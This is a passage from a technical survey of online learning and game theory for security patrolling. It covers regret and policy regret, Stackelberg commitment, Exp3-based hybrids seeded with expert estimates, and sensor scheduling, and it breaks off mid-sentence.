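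Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which attackers react to one sequence of checks while the defender makes another. They add that an algorithm can achieve low regret by making the benchmark worse. Suppose that whenever a patrol visits a certain checkpoint, smugglers cross only at night the next day, when no patrol can catch them. A patrol that goes there every day catches nobody after the first day, but its regret hardly grows, because a patrol anywhere else would have caught nobody on those days either.

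### A defender with high regret and low losses

Suppose a park has one patrol and two areas, a river and a plateau. In every round, a poacher goes to one of them, and the patrol catches him if it is in the same area. A poacher who escapes earns 1 in either place. The park loses 1 if he escapes from the river, where a rare antelope breeds, and 0.2 if he escapes from the plateau. The park loses nothing if the patrol catches him, so the reward for a catch is 1 at the river and 0.2 on the plateau.

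If both sides use *no-regret* algorithms, whose average regret per round approaches zero in the long run, the patrol catches the poacher in at most half of his raids in each area. If it caught him in more than half of his plateau raids, for example, he would have escaped more often by going to the river on those days, and always choosing the river would have done better than his algorithm.

Let a be the share of raids at the river. A permanent patrol there would earn a per round, and one on the plateau would earn 0.2(1 − a). Since the patrol catches at most half of the raids in each area, it earns at most the average of these two numbers. But low regret requires it to earn at least the larger one. Both can be true only if the numbers are equal, which gives a = 1/6. The patrol earns 1/6 per round, and the park loses

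1/6 + 0.2 × 5/6 − 1/6 = 1/6,

or about 0.167 per round.

Suppose the park stops learning and sends the patrol to the river with probability 0.55 and to the plateau with probability 0.45 in every round. A poacher who works this out goes to the plateau, where he escapes 55% of the time, compared with 45% at the river. The park loses 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 per round. If the poacher learns quickly, the park loses 110 over 1,000 rounds instead of 167.

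The fixed probabilities fail when judged by regret. The patrol earns 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 per round, while a permanent patrol on the plateau would have earned 0.2 from the same raids, so the regret stays at 0.11 per round. But moving the patrol to the plateau to reduce this regret would draw poachers back to the river. The fixed probabilities protect the river by making it unattractive to poachers, and the patrol's rewards don't include this benefit.

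The park does best by covering the river with probability just above one half. The poacher then barely prefers the plateau, and the park loses 0.1. This is the game's Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side publicly commits to probabilities and the other responds in its own best interest. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that, under mild conditions, the committed side can secure roughly this result against any opponent with a low-regret algorithm by using the same probabilities in every round. The poacher therefore doesn't need to see the probabilities, as long as he has time to learn them.

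A poacher learns more easily when coverage is further above one half. At a coverage of 0.55, he needs about 200 raids in each area before the difference in his escape rates is twice its standard error. At 0.6, he needs about 50, and the park's loss rises only to 0.12.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, *policy regret*. It compares the defender's result with what a fixed choice would have achieved from the first round, with attackers reacting to that choice. If fₜ is the loss in round t, which may depend on every check so far, and Xₜ is the location the defender checks, policy regret is

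E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

When attackers fix everything in advance, this equals ordinary regret.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every reactive attacker. The proof uses an attacker who reacts only to the first check. Let y be a location that the defender's algorithm checks first with probability p. If the patrol starts at y, the loss is 1 in every later round, wherever the patrol goes; otherwise the loss is always 0. The expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while a permanent patrol at any other location would have lost nothing. Exp3 with four locations starts at y with probability 1/4, so its policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 250. Its ordinary regret is zero because every location has the same loss in any given round.

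Arora and colleagues also describe an attacker designed specifically against Exp3. He runs a copy of the algorithm on the patrol's record and sets the loss at each location equal to the copy's current probability of choosing it. This makes Exp3's probabilities nearly even, so with four locations it loses about 0.25 per round. A patrol that always stays at one location loses much less, because the attacker still sets losses as if the patrol were running Exp3. After each loss, his copy lowers the probability of that location, and he lowers the loss there to match.

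Guarantees become possible if attackers forget. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current check and the previous m. The defender can then divide the run into blocks of τ rounds, stay at one location throughout each block and give Exp3 the block's average result as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the attacker remembers only the current location, so the remaining rounds show what a permanent patrol there would achieve. If R(n) is the ordinary regret bound for n rounds and τ is larger than m, policy regret is at most

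τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks raise the first term because Exp3 makes fewer decisions. They lower the second, which covers the rounds in which the attacker still remembers the previous location. With blocks of (7K ln K)^(−1/3)·T^(1/3) rounds, the bound for Exp3 is

(m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3),

plus smaller terms. For four locations and 10,000 rounds, the blocks last about six rounds. The bound is about 3,100 if attackers remember one round and 6,300 if they remember three, compared with 619 for Exp3's ordinary regret.

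Policy regret against a fixed location is still a poor standard for patrols. If smugglers avoid wherever the patrol was yesterday, a patrol that never moves catches almost nobody, so doing as well as it does means little. Fixed probabilities are a better comparison, as in the park. A defender can also use blocks to choose among a few coverage vectors, keeping one for a whole block and recording the total damage. The defender still draws the patrol locations afresh each round, so long blocks don't make them predictable.

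*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a sensible strategy has high ordinary regret. If a player's last two choices were the same, repeating that choice earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If the last two choices differed, the player earns 0. Repeating one choice forever earns 1/2 per round, as much as any plan can, but its regret is about T/2 because a different choice would have earned 1 in almost every round. The paper also cites a 2014 proof by Dekel and others that policy regret of order T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for bandit algorithms.

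Their second, more encouraging result is that low ordinary regret also implies low policy regret if both players use no-regret algorithms whose probabilities change little when a few recent moves change. Exp3 is stable in this sense. However, the policy-regret comparison replaces only the last m choices before each round with a single fixed choice, where m is well below √T. It doesn't cover committing to fixed probabilities for the whole run, so the result doesn't contradict the park's gain from such a commitment.

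### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Suppose one attack comes in every round, all K locations are equally valuable, and the defender scores 1 if the attack is caught and the attacker scores 1 if it escapes. The scores always sum to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. An attacker who reacts to the defender then gains no lasting advantage over a no-regret algorithm.

Each location belongs to a fraction k/K of the possible monitored sets, so a fixed set catches k/K of the attacks on average across those sets, wherever the attacks fall. The best set does at least as well as the average, so a no-regret defender catches at least k/K of the attacks in the long run. The attacker can keep the defender from averaging more than that by choosing locations uniformly at random. Game theorists call k/K the value of the game, the average that the defender can guarantee whatever the attacker does.

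This argument uses only the attacks that occurred, not those that would have occurred under a different policy, so the objection to the benchmark does not affect it. With ten locations, two checks per round, 100,000 rounds and γ = 0.022, Exp3.M is guaranteed an average of at least 18,500 catches, or 0.185 per round, compared with the game's value of 0.2.

Wang and Masoud use their variant of Exp3.M to extend the result to a number of checks that varies randomly around a steady average ν. When both sides use no-regret algorithms, the defender's average payoff approaches ν/K and the attacker's approaches 1 − ν/K. If we assume only that the number of checks stays between a and b, the attacker's long-run average payoff cannot exceed 1 − a/K. An attacker who knows the coverage can get at least 1 − b/K by choosing the least covered location, whose coverage is at most b/K.

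In one simulation, a hacker and a defender played 100,000 rounds on ten locations. The hacker used Exp3, and the defender checked one to three locations per round, two on average. The defender's average reward settled fairly quickly near 0.2 and the hacker's near 0.8, with small fluctuations.

A defender who picked two locations uniformly at random would also have averaged 0.2, starting from the first round, even against a hacker who knew the strategy. The simulation therefore confirms the equilibrium but does not show a benefit from learning.

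Learning helps when attackers have habits. Suppose half of the attacks fall on one location and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. Checking all locations equally often still catches 20,000 out of 100,000, while Exp3.M with the same γ is guaranteed to catch about 52,700 on average. Exp3.M may catch about 1,500 fewer than equal checking if the attackers have no habits to learn.

### Locations of unequal value

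Checking every location with equal probability no longer guarantees the defender the value of the game when some locations are worth more than others. Suppose three locations are worth 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the defender can check one per round. If the attacker escapes, he gains what the location is worth and the defender loses the same amount. Against equal-probability checks, the attacker goes to location 1 every time, escapes in two-thirds of the rounds on average, and so averages 2/3 per round.

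The defender does better by making all three equally attractive. If location i has value μᵢ and coverage pᵢ, an attacker there expects μᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Setting this equal to the same number v at every location gives pᵢ = 1 − v/μᵢ. The coverage probabilities must sum to 1, so

v = (3 − 1)/(1/1 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.5) = 2/4.25 = 0.47.

The attacker, in turn, leaves the defender with no favourite location by making each attack share inversely proportional to value.

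| Location | Value | Coverage | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Nearly half of the attacks fall on the location the defender checks least. A defender who counted attacks and ignored values would send more patrols there, and the attacker would then gain more at location 1.

Wang and Masoud point out that the game is not constant-sum if the defender scores the value of its catches, because the attacker's choice changes the amount at stake. Scoring losses instead makes the game constant-sum and leaves regret unchanged. An Exp3 defender who multiplies each catch by the location's value therefore limits the attacker's average gain to 0.47 plus the defender's regret per round. A defender who already knows the values can compute the coverage in the table and use it from the start. Exp3 has the advantage if attackers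 depart from the equilibrium, for example because they have other preferences.

The correct version of Wang and Masoud's formula is in the proof of the upper limit in their Theorem 4, which divides by the sum of the reciprocals of the values. The theorem as stated divides by the sum of the values. In the example, the stated formula gives 2/2.3 = 0.87, which is more than the attacker could average even if the defender checked every location equally often.

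The proof also assumes that the result always rises as more locations come under attack. If location 3 were worth only 0.4, the formula would give 0.42 for all three locations but 0.44 for the first two. The attacker would then ignore location 3, and the defender would leave it unchecked. The defender should therefore compute the formula for the most valuable location, then for the top two, and so on, and use the number of locations that gives the largest result.

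In the park, the same formula gives 1/(1 + 1/0.2) = 1/6 for the two areas, which is the loss the no-regret patrol suffered. It is also the most the park can lose on average, apart from regret, even if poachers want to do as much harm as possible. The no-regret patrol therefore gets only its worst-case guarantee and gains nothing from these poachers being equally happy in either area.

### Attackers who plan against a learner

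Attackers can also benefit from committing to a strategy. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a player facing any no-regret algorithm can secure close to its own Stackelberg value. In the park, poachers could go to the river in 20% of rounds and to the plateau in 80%. Guarding the river earns the patrol 0.2 per round and guarding the plateau earns 0.16, so the patrol's algorithm learns to stay at the river. The poachers then escape 80% of the time instead of 50%, but the park loses slightly less than before, 0.16 per round, because the successful raids are on the plateau, where they do little harm.

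Planners can gain even more in some games by changing their behaviour over time. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reviews results on *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose an option whose past total is close to the best. Exp3 does this except when it explores. Against such algorithms, a planner's gain above the Stackelberg value can grow in proportion to T. The planner may first use some rounds to build a misleading record and then exploit it.

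Algorithms with low *swap regret* prevent this extra gain. Swap regret compares the defender's loss with what it would have been if the defender had replaced every check of one location with a check of another, such as location 5 for location 2, with a separate substitution for each location. With only two options, low ordinary regret is enough. Even when an attacker plans successfully, a no-regret defender's average loss exceeds its worst-case guarantee by at most the regret per round.

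### Learning which probabilities to commit to

The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the police at Los Angeles airport have used algorithms to compute Stackelberg coverage. These algorithms need the attacker's payoffs, which security agencies usually have to estimate from expert judgment and old records. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for a defender who knows what kinds of attackers exist but not which will come.

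In each round, the defender chooses a coverage vector, and an attacker of some type sees it and strikes the location that is best for him. Regret here compares the defender's results with those of the best fixed coverage vector against the same sequence of attackers, each of whom would have responded to that vector. This benchmark therefore includes the deterrence that Exp3.M's benchmark leaves out.

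There are infinitely many possible coverage vectors, but the defender needs to consider only a finite number. Suppose the park also faces trophy hunters, who earn 1 at the river and 0.5 on the plateau. The meat poachers from before raid the river when its coverage is below 1/2, and the trophy hunters raid it when its coverage is below 2/3. Between these thresholds, no raider switches targets and the park's loss changes linearly with coverage, so the best coverage must lie at or just beside an end point. Just above 1/2, the park loses 0.1 to each meat poacher and 0.5 to each trophy hunter. Just above 2/3, it loses 0.133 to each raider of either type. The higher coverage is better if more than one raider in twelve is a trophy hunter.

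If the defender learns each raider's type after the attack, it can work out what that raider would have done under every candidate coverage. This gives it full information, and regret grows as √T. If it sees only where the raider struck, it can still tell the types apart at a coverage of 0.6, because trophy hunters go to the river and meat poachers go to the plateau. At 0.7 both types go to the plateau, so the location no longer reveals the type. Balcan and colleagues set aside some rounds for informative coverages like 0.6, and their regret bound grows as T^(2/3). When a run becomes 1,000 times longer, this bound on regret per round falls by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for a √T bound.

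Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024), in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, extended the game to include conditions that both sides see before acting, such as weather or traffic. They obtained the same two rates, apart from logarithmic factors, if either the conditions or the attacker types are random. If an adversary controls both, no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

In *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) achieved √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, even when the defender sees only which target was attacked. They represent each coverage by a list of its payoffs against each type of attacker. In the park, the list for meat poachers and trophy hunters is (−0.1, −0.5) for coverage just above 1/2 and (−0.133, −0.133) for coverage just above 2/3. The average payoff is the sum of these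 numbers weighted by the unknown shares of the types, so an algorithm for linear problems can learn from the payoff in every round.

Several attackers may also come at once. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with attacker types drawn at random from an unknown distribution. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows any sequence of attackers, each of whom may strike several targets. The defender needs to know only the total number of attacks on each target. The paper proves a √T bound with no extra factor of ln T and shows that no algorithm can improve on √T.

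Computation is another obstacle, since the number of candidate coverages can grow exponentially. Chen, Ji and Han (2026), in *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, avoid listing them. Their follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm adds noise to the observed frequencies of attacker types, then finds the best coverage for the perturbed frequencies by integer programming, a standard optimisation technique. To use it, the defender must learn each attacker's type after the round.

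All these methods assume that the defender knows the payoffs of every attacker type. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption unreasonable for security, because the defender would have to know which targets every possible attacker prefers. Their algorithm doesn't need the payoffs in advance. It repeatedly estimates how common each type is, maps how the common types respond to coverage, and discards coverages that are clearly poor. If the defender learns each attacker's type but not that type's payoffs, regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

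If the defender sees only which target was attacked, no useful guarantee is possible. In the hardest games, only a tiny range of coverages benefits the defender, and all the others look the same to the defender. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the unavoidable regret is of order 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. A real attacker's response may stay the same over much wider ranges of coverage, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs cannot assume this.

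The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Work | Attackers | Payoffs known in advance? | Regret if the defender sees types | Regret if it sees only targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues, 2015 | One per round, any sequence | Yes | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | One per round, with side information | Yes | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Balcan and colleagues, 2025 | One per round, with side information | Yes | – | √T |
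| Personnat and colleagues, 2025 | Several per round, random types | Yes | √T | √T |
| Chen, Ji and Han, 2026 | One per round, any sequence | Yes | √T | – |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Several per round, any sequence | Yes | √T | √T |
| Bollini and colleagues, 2026 | One per round, random types | No | √T | No useful bound |

The 2015 result depends on the defender knowing the payoffs of a limited set of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, regret can grow in proportion to T even when the defender learns each attacker's type after the round.

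These reactive attackers respond to the current coverage and don't plan beyond the current round. The models therefore leave out a poacher who raids the plateau this month to draw patrols away from the river. They also leave out one who can see only where patrols went last month, because the learning defender may have changed its coverage since then.

### Regret or commitment as the standard

The argument for using ordinary regret is that the defender needs to know very little. Exp3.M doesn't require a list of attacker types, their payoffs, or an assumption that they respond sensibly. It also does better against careless attackers. If poachers keep going to the river out of habit, a learning patrol soon stays there and the park loses almost nothing, while a patrol committed to covering the river with probability 0.55 keeps losing an average of 0.45 per round.

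The argument for commitment is that the defender wants to prevent damage, which depends on where attackers choose to go. Low regret guarantees a good response to the attacks that happened, but it doesn't account for attacks the defender deterred. When attackers' goals differ from the defender's, as the meat poachers' do, a good commitment can steer them towards places where they do less harm.

The choice depends on how well the defender knows the attackers. The poachers might instead be collectors, who value each area exactly as the park does. If the park commits to a river coverage of 0.55, collectors raid the river and the park loses 0.45 per round. The no-regret patrol loses 0.167 per round to either kind of poacher if the poachers also learn. Committing is therefore better only if the park is more than about 83% sure that it faces meat poachers. This threshold is the same for any river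 coverage between 1/2 and 5/6, though higher coverage within that range reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss.

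## Starting from an expert estimate of the attacker

A defender who is unsure about the attackers can combine commitment to an equilibrium strategy with learning. Border officers often have some idea of what smugglers want, and an equilibrium based on that idea gives sensible coverage from the first round. But if the idea is wrong, the coverage stays wrong however many smugglers get through. Exp3 starts with even coverage and may need hundreds of rounds to improve, but it can recover from a bad start. Klíma and colleagues tested four ways of combining the two in their 2015 border study.

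### A border game with a mistaken expert

In each round, an attacker crosses at one of K zones. The defender scores 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise. The attacker values each zone at some vᵢ between 0 and 1, depending for example on how easy the terrain is, and loses 0.5 if a patrol catches him. He chooses the zone with the highest vᵢ − 0.5cᵢ, where cᵢ is the share of past rounds in which a patrol was there. The adversarial attacker in the group's earlier simulations scored zones the same way.

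The equilibrium coverage makes the most valuable zones equally attractive to the attacker. Suppose one patrol protects eight zones, three with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and five with values of at most 0.5. Coverage of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133 lowers the score of each of the top three zones to 0.633, and the other five need no coverage.

This plan can fail even when none of the expert's estimates is off by more than 0.08. If the expert estimates the top three values as 0.95, 0.8 and 0.62, the computed coverage is 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The attacker's true scores are then 0.575, 0.625 and 0.7, so he soon settles on the third zone, where no patrol catches him.

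Klíma and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of 1,000 rounds with eight zones and one patrol. They ran it 1,000 times with new zone values, and gave the defender estimates with a random error of up to ε in each value. The equilibrium computed from the exact values kept performing well after the attacker had learned it. When it was computed from the estimates, the share of crossers caught fell as the attacker learned, and for ε of 0.15 or more it dropped below the 12.5% that a patrol choosing zones at random catches. They used ε = 0.1 for most other tests because the equilibrium still beat random choice at that level but left room for improvement.

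### Four hybrids

The study calls its hybrids COMB1 to COMB4.

- COMB1 starts Exp3 as if it had already played a number of rounds against an attacker who follows the estimated equilibrium.
- COMB2 patrols according to the equilibrium, with 10% of coverage spread evenly, and switches permanently to Exp3 once Exp3's estimated total is higher.
- COMB3 makes the same comparison but can switch back and forth throughout the run.
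- COMB4 chooses among Exp3 and three equilibria, each based on different random errors in the zone values, as if three experts had given separate opinions.

With one patrol, COMB1 sets Exp3's estimated total for each zone to τ times the probability that the attacker goes there in equilibrium, where τ is the number of imagined rounds. In this game, the defender values every catch equally, so in equilibrium the attacker must choose all partially covered zones equally often. In the example above, he would choose each of the top three zones a third of the time, although their coverage ranges from 0.133 to 0.533. These starting totals therefore show which zones matter but not how to divide the patrol among them.

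### Scoring the strategy not in use

COMB2, COMB3 and COMB4 also use importance weighting, to estimate how a strategy would have performed in rounds when the patrol followed another. Suppose the patrol follows the equilibrium and catches someone in zone i. If the equilibrium covers that zone with probability nᵢ and Exp3 would have covered it with probability eᵢ, the catch adds 1 to the equilibrium's total and eᵢ/nᵢ to Exp3's. Like Exp3's own estimates, this estimate is correct on average, provided nᵢ includes the 10% exploration. When the patrol follows Exp3, a catch adds 1 to Exp3's total and nᵢ/eᵢ to the equilibrium's.

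These scores can be very noisy. In the example, the mistaken equilibrium covers the third zone only through exploration, with probability 0.1/8 = 0.0125. If Exp3's weights are still equal, Exp3 would cover that zone with probability 0.125, so one catch there adds 10 to Exp3's score. With γ = 0.2, the same catch multiplies the zone's weight by e², or 7.4, and a second catch would add about 35. But even if the attacker crosses there every round, the patrol has a 28% chance of catching nobody in the first 100 rounds. COMB2 can therefore switch permanently because of one lucky catch, or keep a failing equilibrium for a long time. More exploration during the equilibrium phase would reduce this noise.

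Like ordinary regret, the scores don't account for how the attacker would react. He would leave the third zone once Exp3 sent patrols there, so the score overstates what Exp3 would catch after the switch.

### What the simulations found

With eight zones, one patrol and ε = 0.1, COMB2, COMB3 and COMB4 caught more than Exp3 and the mistaken equilibrium in the first 500 rounds. COMB1 was only slightly better than Exp3. COMB4 did best, although its three separate estimates gave it more information than the others had. Real experts may share the same mistaken assumptions, which would reduce this advantage. By round 1,000, all the hybrids and Exp3 had similar results, and they stayed close in a 10,000-round test.

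Klíma and colleagues also changed the attacker's zone values every 200 rounds without telling the defender. After the first change, the exact equilibrium did about as badly as the mistaken one. The hybrids adapted in fewer than 200 rounds and caught slightly more than Exp3 over the whole run.

They then tested COMB-EXP-1 as the learner on 20 zones with two, four, six or eight patrols. They again ran 1,000 rounds and 1,000 repetitions with ε = 0.1.

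| Patrols | Catch rate by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | The learner caught almost twice as many as the mistaken equilibrium and beat every hybrid |
| 4 | 20% | COMB3 overtook the learner after the halfway point, and COMB4 did better still |
| 6 | 30% | The mistaken equilibrium came closer to the learner |
| 8 | 40% | The mistaken equilibrium overtook the learner, and COMB3 and COMB4 came close to the exact equilibrium |

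The same error matters less when there are more patrols. If the 20 values are evenly spaced, the exact equilibrium for two patrols covers only the top six zones, with probabilities from 0.57 down to 0.10. Underestimating the value of one of these zones by 0.1 lowers its coverage by about 0.17, which can leave it with almost none. With eight patrols, average coverage across the border is 0.4 instead of 0.1, so after a similar error the attacker usually still faces a substantial chance of meeting a patrol in the zone it chooses.

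COMB1 and COMB2 gained less from the better equilibria because neither can return to the equilibrium after leaving it. COMB3 and COMB4 are therefore better when the estimate is reasonably good. With few patrols and many locations, the learner alone is safer unless the estimate is very accurate. The study says that the hybrids keep Exp3's theoretical guarantees but leaves a formal analysis to future work.

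### Seeding the weights of Exp3.M

A defender can also put an expert's coverage estimate directly into Exp3.M. Solving the coverage formula for a location's share of the total weight gives

sᵢ = (pᵢ/k − γ/K)/(1 − γ),

where pᵢ is the coverage the expert recommends. If the starting weights equal these shares, the first round has exactly that coverage.

The shares also imply a level of confidence in the expert's estimate. With five locations, two patrols and γ = 0.2, a location attacked every round gains an average of 0.08 in log weight per round. If the expert recommends coverage of 0.8 at location 1 and 0.15 at location 5, the shares are 0.45 and 0.044, a difference of 2.33 in log weight. Starting from equal weights, location 1 would build that lead after about 29 rounds of attacks there and none at location 5.

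The defender multiplies all the log weights by τ/29 to start with a lead of τ imagined rounds instead. This keeps the expert's ranking but changes how strongly the algorithm follows it.

| Location | Expert's coverage | Share of weight | Lead over location 5, in rounds | First coverage with τ = 10 | First coverage with τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 29 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.263 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
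| 3 | 0.30 | 0.138 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 11 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The formula fails if the expert recommends coverage at or below the floor of kγ/K, here 0.08, for any location, because that location's share would be zero or negative. An equilibrium often gives some locations no coverage, so the defender has to mix it with even coverage first. The even coverage must make up more than a fraction γ of the mixture to keep every share positive.

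The version of COMB1 for several patrols uses 90% equilibrium coverage and 10% even coverage. This mix can still be a strong commitment to the equilibrium. With 20 zones, four patrols, 1,000 rounds and the study's learning rate, a zone with equilibrium coverage of 0.8 starts about 104 rounds ahead of one with none.

### The price of a confident mistake

The table gives the approximate number of catches if the first 100 attacks all hit location 1, as the expert expects, and if they all hit location 5, which the expert ranked last. These numbers are calculated from the average growth of the weights.

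| Start | Attacks at location 1 | Attacks at location 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 93 | 93 |
| 10 imagined rounds | 96 | 89 |
| 29 imagined rounds | 99 | 77 |
| 100 imagined rounds | 100 | 24 |

With τ = 100, location 5 must be attacked for about 77 rounds before it joins the top two, and patrols rarely check it until shortly before then. If these are the only two possibilities, using the expert's coverage as given is worthwhile only if the expert has at least a 72% chance of being right. The threshold is 91% for 100 imagined rounds and 60% for 10. The possible gain is small here because Exp3.M quickly finds a single busy location on its own. The gain can be larger when attacks are spread over several locations, because Exp3.M takes longer to learn them.

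The regret bound for Exp3.M also changes when the starting weights are unequal. The same proof then gives a bound with the average of ln(1/(ksᵢ)) over the k best locations in place of ln(K/k). In the example, equal starting weights contribute 23 to the bound. Starting from the expert's coverage lowers this to 9 if locations 1 and 2 are best, but raises it to 50 if locations 4 and 5 are. With 100 imagined rounds, the 50 becomes 149.

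*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an algorithm for one patrol guarantees regret of at most B against a favoured location, its worst-case regret against some other location is at least of order KT/B. A defender that sees the result at every location can have constant regret against one favourite while barely increasing its regret against the others. A single patrol cannot do this because it has to give up checks at the favourite to find out whether another location is better.

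Lattimore also gives bounds for the loss version of Exp3 with a favoured starting location. With 20 locations and 10,000 rounds, equal weights give a bound of about 1,550 at every location. Lowering the bound to 500 at the favoured location raises it to about 3,540 at the others. Lowering it to 200 raises the others above 10,000, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds. An attacker who learns which location the defender favours can use another.

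### Weighing several experts

A defender can also blend strategies instead of switching between them. Exp4.MP, which Vural and colleagues designed for this purpose, averages the experts' coverage vectors according to the experts' weights, then draws locations as Exp3.M does. After the round, it credits every expert for each catch in proportion to the coverage that expert recommended at that location.

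Suppose four patrols guard 20 locations with γ = 0.1, and two equally weighted experts recommend coverage of 0.8 and 0.1 at the same location. The blended coverage is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.425. A catch worth 1 there has an estimated reward of 1/0.425 ≈ 2.35, so the first expert gets credit of 1.88 and the second gets 0.24. One surprising catch therefore shifts the blend without completely changing the strategy. The regret bound compares the algorithm with the best expert, whatever strategy that expert follows.

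Past records can replace a human expert. Gholami, Yadav and colleagues (2019), in *Don’t Put All Your Strategies in One Basket*, combine a poaching forecast with an online learner. They warn that rangers mostly patrol near their posts or in areas that are easy to reach, so the records contain little information about the rest of the park. Their hybrid, MINION, averages each method's reward over the rounds in which it used that method, adds random noise, and follows the method with the higher result. This avoids the large ratios in COMB3's scores, but the unused method's score doesn't change until MINION tries it again.

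The researchers simulated 25 locations for 200 rounds. When poachers attacked with fixed probabilities, the learner did better than the forecast if the forecast's average error was 0.2 or 0.4, and worse if it was 0.1. MINION did better than both in all nine settings. Against poachers who responded to past patrols, however, the learner alone did best in all six settings. The forecast never changed during the game, so MINION made no use of the learner's results in the rounds when it followed the forecast.

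### Learning the uncertain part of the game

Sometimes the defender knows most of the game and must learn only one part. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) starts with a conjectured model of an intrusion and corrects it by Bayesian learning as evidence arrives. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the learner knows its own payoffs and how likely each of several possible opponents is. It uses these probabilities to choose a learning algorithm before the game begins, so it doesn't have to rely on a single estimate.

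*Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) studies a defender who doesn't know how reliable its sensors are. An intruder crosses a network of regions along one of several paths, while the defender chooses which way each sensor faces. Sensors detect independently, so the chance of missing the intruder is the product of each reading's chance of missing him. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The defender wants to keep the sum low without too high a cost for turning sensors, while the intruder wants a high sum and a low-cost path.

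If all sensors have the same unknown detection probability, the defender estimates it from past readings and limits the estimate to a plausible range. The defender then computes the equilibrium for that estimate, draws the sensor directions and records which readings detected the intruder. A simulation used a true probability of 0.8, ten defender schedules and 20 intruder paths, with 10 to 20 readings for each combination of schedule and path. Over 1,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. It was higher when the intruder played the true equilibrium than when he chose paths with random probabilities.

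The defender learns quickly because every reading helps estimate the same number. After ten rounds, it has at least 100 readings, and the estimate has a standard error of at most 0.04. The theoretical bound is of little use for a run as short as 1,000 rounds, because at 95% confidence it is about 73,000, while the detection part of the payoff can account for at most about 16,000 of regret.

When each sensor has its own detection probability, the defender also has to explore, using optimistic estimates like those in UCB. Suppose there are 50 paths and eight sensors that can each face one of four directions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bound is 113√T if the defender learns the sensors' probabilities, compared with 1,810√T if it learns the payoff of every combination separately.

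Bhargav and colleagues also found a faster way to compute the equilibrium. Eight sensors with four directions each have 65,536 joint schedules, but the payoffs add up across sensors, so the algorithm needs only 32 weights. Exp3.M similarly avoids keeping a weight for every monitored set. On a grid of 19 by 19 cells with 50 paths, their method took 11.8 seconds, compared with 365 seconds for the standard method, which keeps one weight per schedule. With three sensors, their method was slightly slower, taking 3.65 seconds instead of 3.04.

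The learning method needs more feedback than Exp3.M, because the defender must find out the intruder's path after every round, even if no sensor detected him. Network administrators may be able to reconstruct the path from logs, but a border patrol usually cannot.

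## Changing team sizes, inspection costs and patrol constraints

Exp3.M assumes that the defender can check any k locations in every round and that all checks cost the same. Few real teams meet these assumptions, because guards fall ill, remote areas take more fuel to reach, and a foot patrol can only search places along one route. Researchers have adapted Exp3.M and follow-the-perturbed-leader to such constraints, but several of the proofs contain errors. In two cases, a small counterexample disproves the published bound.

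### When the number of patrols changes

Wang and Masoud call their variant of Exp3.M Exp3.M-VP, for "variable plays", and also use it in their equilibrium results. At the start of round t, the defender learns the number of available patrols, kₜ, which is between a and b. This number may come from a duty roster or from a rule that adds patrols after recent catches. The defender then follows Exp3.M with kₜ in place of k in the cap, the coverage formula, the draw and the update. The weights carry over between rounds even when the team size changes.

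The table shows the effect for five locations with weights of 5.85, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and γ = 0.2. The last column gives the average amount that an attack worth 1 adds to the log weight of an uncapped location.

| Patrols this round | Coverage of location 1 | Coverage of each other location | Average gain in log weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.121 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

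No single fixed set can serve as the benchmark when the team size changes. Wang and Masoud use nested sets instead, in which the chosen pair contains the chosen single location, the chosen three contain the pair, and so on. This amounts to a fixed priority list, from which the defender always monitors the first kₜ locations. If G is the total reward of the best list, the paper bounds the expected regret by

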